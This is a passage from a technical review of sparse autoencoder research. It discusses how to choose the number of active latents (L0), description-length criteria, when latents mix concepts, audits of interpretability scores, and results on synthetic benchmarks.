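Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. They also ran more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can detect a known concept from only a few latents. The scores peaked at about the same L0. At layer 12 of Gemma, similarity was lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which would make them too sparse.

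The measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at choosing an exact one. At layer 5 of Gemma, the measure's curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200. The measure also agreed less with sparse probing at high L0. At layer 12, an SAE with an L0 of 750 seemed to have some cleaner latents than one with an L0 of 200, but also some that were more mixed. A single L0 may therefore be too low for some latents and too high for others. An algorithm that used the measure to adjust L0 during training worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

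A low similarity also doesn't show that a dictionary is correct. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so a random dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, would have an average similarity of about 0.017. Related features, such as breeds of dog, may also have similar directions in the network, in which case an SAE that represented them correctly would score worse on this measure.

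Sparse probing is more direct evidence, but it may favour a high L0. Chanin tested it on synthetic data and points out that it doesn't penalise a latent for being active too often, because the classifier can learn its own threshold. As L0 rose in those tests, the dictionary vectors still matched the true features well. But the latents' accuracy as detectors, measured by an F1 score that counts both false activations and missed examples, peaked and then fell in most designs. The best L0 can therefore depend on whether a researcher needs accurate dictionary vectors or accurate activations.

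### Can description length choose L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length can't be used to choose L0 at a given width, because comparing description lengths requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction. This applies to Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure, which compares SAEs at the same loss. At a fixed width, changing L0 also changes the loss, so usually at most one L0 gives the chosen loss, and setting the loss tolerance already determines L0.

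The objection doesn't apply to measures that also count the bits for the remaining error, such as those of Ramírez and Sapiro and of Fel and colleagues. The table gives a rough illustration with the 50-feature model, whose activations have a total variance of about 8.4. It uses target errors of 5% and 25% of that variance, and assumes that the error at an L0 of 5 is spread evenly over the 50 feature directions and that the SAEs at L0s of 11 and 18 need no correction.

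| L0 | Bits to identify the latents | Bits to correct the error, 5% target | Total, 5% target | Bits to correct the error, 25% target | Total, 25% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 68 | 89 | 10 | 31 |
| 11 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 18 | 44 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The table leaves out the latents' strengths, which would add less than one bit per active latent and wouldn't change the order. The true L0 gives the shortest description with the stricter target, but the SAE with mixed latents does with the looser one. The switch happens at a target of about 22%, close to the 20% that Fel and colleagues used in part of their study. The table compares only three values of L0, and a value between 5 and 11 might give an even shorter description.

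At a given L0, clean latents don't give a shorter description than mixed ones, even when the description includes the remaining error. If two SAEs each use five of 50 latents, identifying those five takes 21 bits in both, and the mixed dictionary leaves less error to correct. Minimising description length can avoid mixing in this example only if a low L0 makes the total description longer.

### When mixing concepts pays

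Mencattini and colleagues add a third quantity, polysemanticity, to L0 and loss. For each dictionary vector, they find the closest true concept and subtract the squared cosine similarity between the two from 1. Polysemanticity is the average of these values over the dictionary, and it is 0 if every vector matches a single concept. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, the six latents for separate properties score 0 and the nine latents for combinations score 0.5. Unlike L0, this measure penalises the lookup table, but computing it requires knowing the true concepts.

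Their general theorem is that a stricter limit on mixing can never reduce the lowest L0 possible at a given loss, or the lowest loss possible at a given L0. This is true because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, so the same would hold for a limit on any property. Under the theorem, avoiding mixing may not raise either minimum.

To show when there is a cost, they use a simplified model. Concepts have perpendicular directions and are either absent or present with a strength of 1, the SAE has no biases, and each latent represents one concept or the sum of several. If no latent mixes concepts and none is active by mistake, then

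L0 + squared error = average number of concepts present

Each concept that is present either has an active latent, which adds 1 to L0, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the error. SAEs whose latents each represent a single concept therefore all lie on one straight line in the plot of L0 against loss. An SAE below that line must have latents that mix concepts.

The 50-feature model roughly follows this rule. At an L0 of 5, the line gives an error of 6. The true dictionary's error of 4.88 is somewhat lower because strengths vary and BatchTopK leaves out the weakest features first. The trained SAE's error of 2.73 is much further below the line.

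Mencattini and colleagues work out when mixing pays for three concepts and a dictionary of two latents. Suppose the best clean SAE represents concepts j and k and leaves out i. It could replace the latent for j with one that is active only when i and j are both present. If both latents may be active at once, this lowers the error when

P(i and j) > P(j without i)

or, put another way, when i is present on more than half of the inputs that contain j.

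They conclude that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. The inequality allows independent concepts to mix. If i occurs on 60% of inputs and j and k each occur on 70%, the combined latent lowers the average error from 0.60 to 0.46. The inequality also allows correlated concepts to stay separate. If i and j each occur on 1% of inputs and together on 0.4%, they occur together 40 times as often as they would by chance, but combining them raises the error from 0.010 to 0.012.

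The first case needs concepts that are present on more than half of all inputs, which is unlikely for most features in a language model. If i is rare, it can be present on more than half of the inputs containing j only if the two are strongly correlated, so for sparse features the two explanations of mixing are more similar than they sound. The simplified model also excludes the decoder bias and the small or negative components that appeared in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's trained SAEs.

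Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the concepts can't all be perpendicular. The SAEs had one to eight active latents and a penalty on mixing. Stricter limits on mixing again meant a higher L0 or loss. They argue that avoiding this trade-off requires changing the training data, because a different architecture or optimiser can't remove the incentive to mix.

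### Two audits of interpretability scores

Mencattini and colleagues also used their theorem to check nine interpretability scores from SAEBench. They took pairs of SAEs in which one was better on L0 or loss and no worse on the other. By their reasoning, the better SAE should have more mixed latents. A score fails on a pair if it rates the better SAE as less mixed, and a random score would fail half the time.

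| Score | Failure rate, TopK SAEs | Failure rate, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | 76% | 79% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

The other four scores failed on more than half of the pairs for both kinds of SAE. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that none of the nine scores clearly tracks mixing, and that automated interpretability, the most expensive, tracks it worst.

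The theorem doesn't justify this test, though. It describes the best possible SAE at each level of L0 and loss, whereas the audit compares individual trained SAEs. An SAE can have both a higher L0 and a higher loss because it is narrow or poorly trained, and neither would make its latents cleaner. Among SAEs of the same design and width, a lower L0 usually comes with a higher loss, so most of the usable pairs probably differ in width. The 89% failure rate may then mean only that wider SAEs scored as more interpretable. That score could be right, since Gao and colleagues also found that latents in wider SAEs were easier to describe.

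Chanin tested scores more directly by comparing them with the known features of a synthetic model. The main comparison covered 35 SAEs of five designs, with L0 from 15 to 45. Sparse probing tracked how well dictionary vectors matched the true features fairly closely, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. But targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether deleting a concept's latents leaves related concepts intact, had almost no correlation with that match at its usual setting. Spurious correlation removal, which measures whether deleting latents can remove a classifier's bias, ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

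Sparse probing did comparatively well in both audits, except on the ReLU SAEs in the first. This somewhat supports using it to search for the true L0. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability this way, because the synthetic features have no meaning in words.

### Does a true L0 exist?

The case for a true L0 assumes that a network has a definite list of features, each with its own direction and each either present or absent. The true L0 is then the number of features present. If features can be very weak, that number depends on how strong a feature must be to count as present. If they are curved, it also depends on the kind of dictionary.

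Suppose every input contains ten circular features like the one described earlier. An SAE with four vectors per circle usually needs 20 active latents, while one that tiles each circle with 24 vectors needs only ten. A block-sparse featurizer needs ten active blocks, with 20 coefficients in total. Counting concepts gives ten and counting coordinates gives 20, and nothing about the network makes either number the correct L0 for every SAE.

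Features can also differ in how many dimensions they need. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, trained SAEs on synthetic clusters with different intrinsic dimensions. TopK had large errors on clusters with more dimensions than k, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU partly adapted their number of active latents. An average L0 might still describe such data, but no fixed k would suit every input.

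Hindupur and colleagues show that each design also has built-in assumptions about the shape of concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU latents work best when a flat boundary separates a concept from everything else, and TopK latents when each concept occupies its own range of directions. Their alternative, SpaDE, selects latents by how close an activation is to learned reference points. It separated concepts better, largely by tiling curved ones, but selecting by distance also makes it more like nearest-neighbour search. A design that fits the geometry better can therefore have latents that resemble entries in a lookup table.

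Even when features are linear, setting L0 to its true value may not be enough to recover them. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations with an average of 60 features present. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 60 while varying the total number of features. When all features were equally common, the average similarity between learned and true vectors fell from 0.98 with about 3,000 features to 0.81 with 6,000, 0.23 with 9,000 and 0.18 with 12,000.

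Choi and colleagues suspected that the encoder caused the poor match to the true features, because it estimates the code in a single step. They replaced it with a procedure that optimises the code separately for each input, and made two smaller changes to stabilise training. The new method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried, including those where some features were much rarer than others. A poor match can therefore have causes other than the wrong L0.

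Recovery can also be very sensitive to k. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment with 128 known features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. They also distinguish recovering features from describing them accurately, explaining the network's computations and being useful for a task. An SAE with the correct L0 could recover the features and still fail at the other three.

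### Testing description length on known features

Synthetic data could show whether the shortest description occurs at the true L0. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a suitable dataset, which Chanin also used to audit the scores. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 34 are present on average. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies in which a narrow feature can occur only with a broader one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features linear, reasoning that an SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed on a language model.

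None of the five SAE designs trained with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45, recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with an F1 score of about 0.88, but reconstructed the activations poorly. Classifiers trained directly on the activations with the correct labels reached an F1 score of 0.97.

Matching pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor latents. They choose latents one at a time, taking the one that best fits the error left by the previous ones. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved while its latents got worse.

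This is a reason for caution about description length as well as the usual plot. When width and L0 are equal, a simple code gives the shortest description length to the design with the least error, as in the earlier comparison of Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. On this benchmark that would be matching pursuit, and Matryoshka would do badly despite having the best latents. Using shorter codewords for common latents could change the ranking, but only if this made up for the difference in error.

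The benchmark measures reconstruction, recovery of features, classification and sparsity, but not description length, so it doesn't show whether minimising description length would give a good L0 within one design. Anthropic's 2023 experiment comes closer to answering this, because its measure of information changed direction at the true number of factors. But it tested dictionary size, not L0, and its data had no hierarchy.

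A direct test would be quick, since training one SAE on the benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU. A researcher could calculate the full description length at each L0, including the remaining error, and check whether it is lowest at the L0 that gives the best latents. That L0 may be lower than 34, because an SAE with 4,096 latents can cover only a quarter of the features, and fewer than 34 of those are present on an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25 for further experiments because it seemed to suit most designs.
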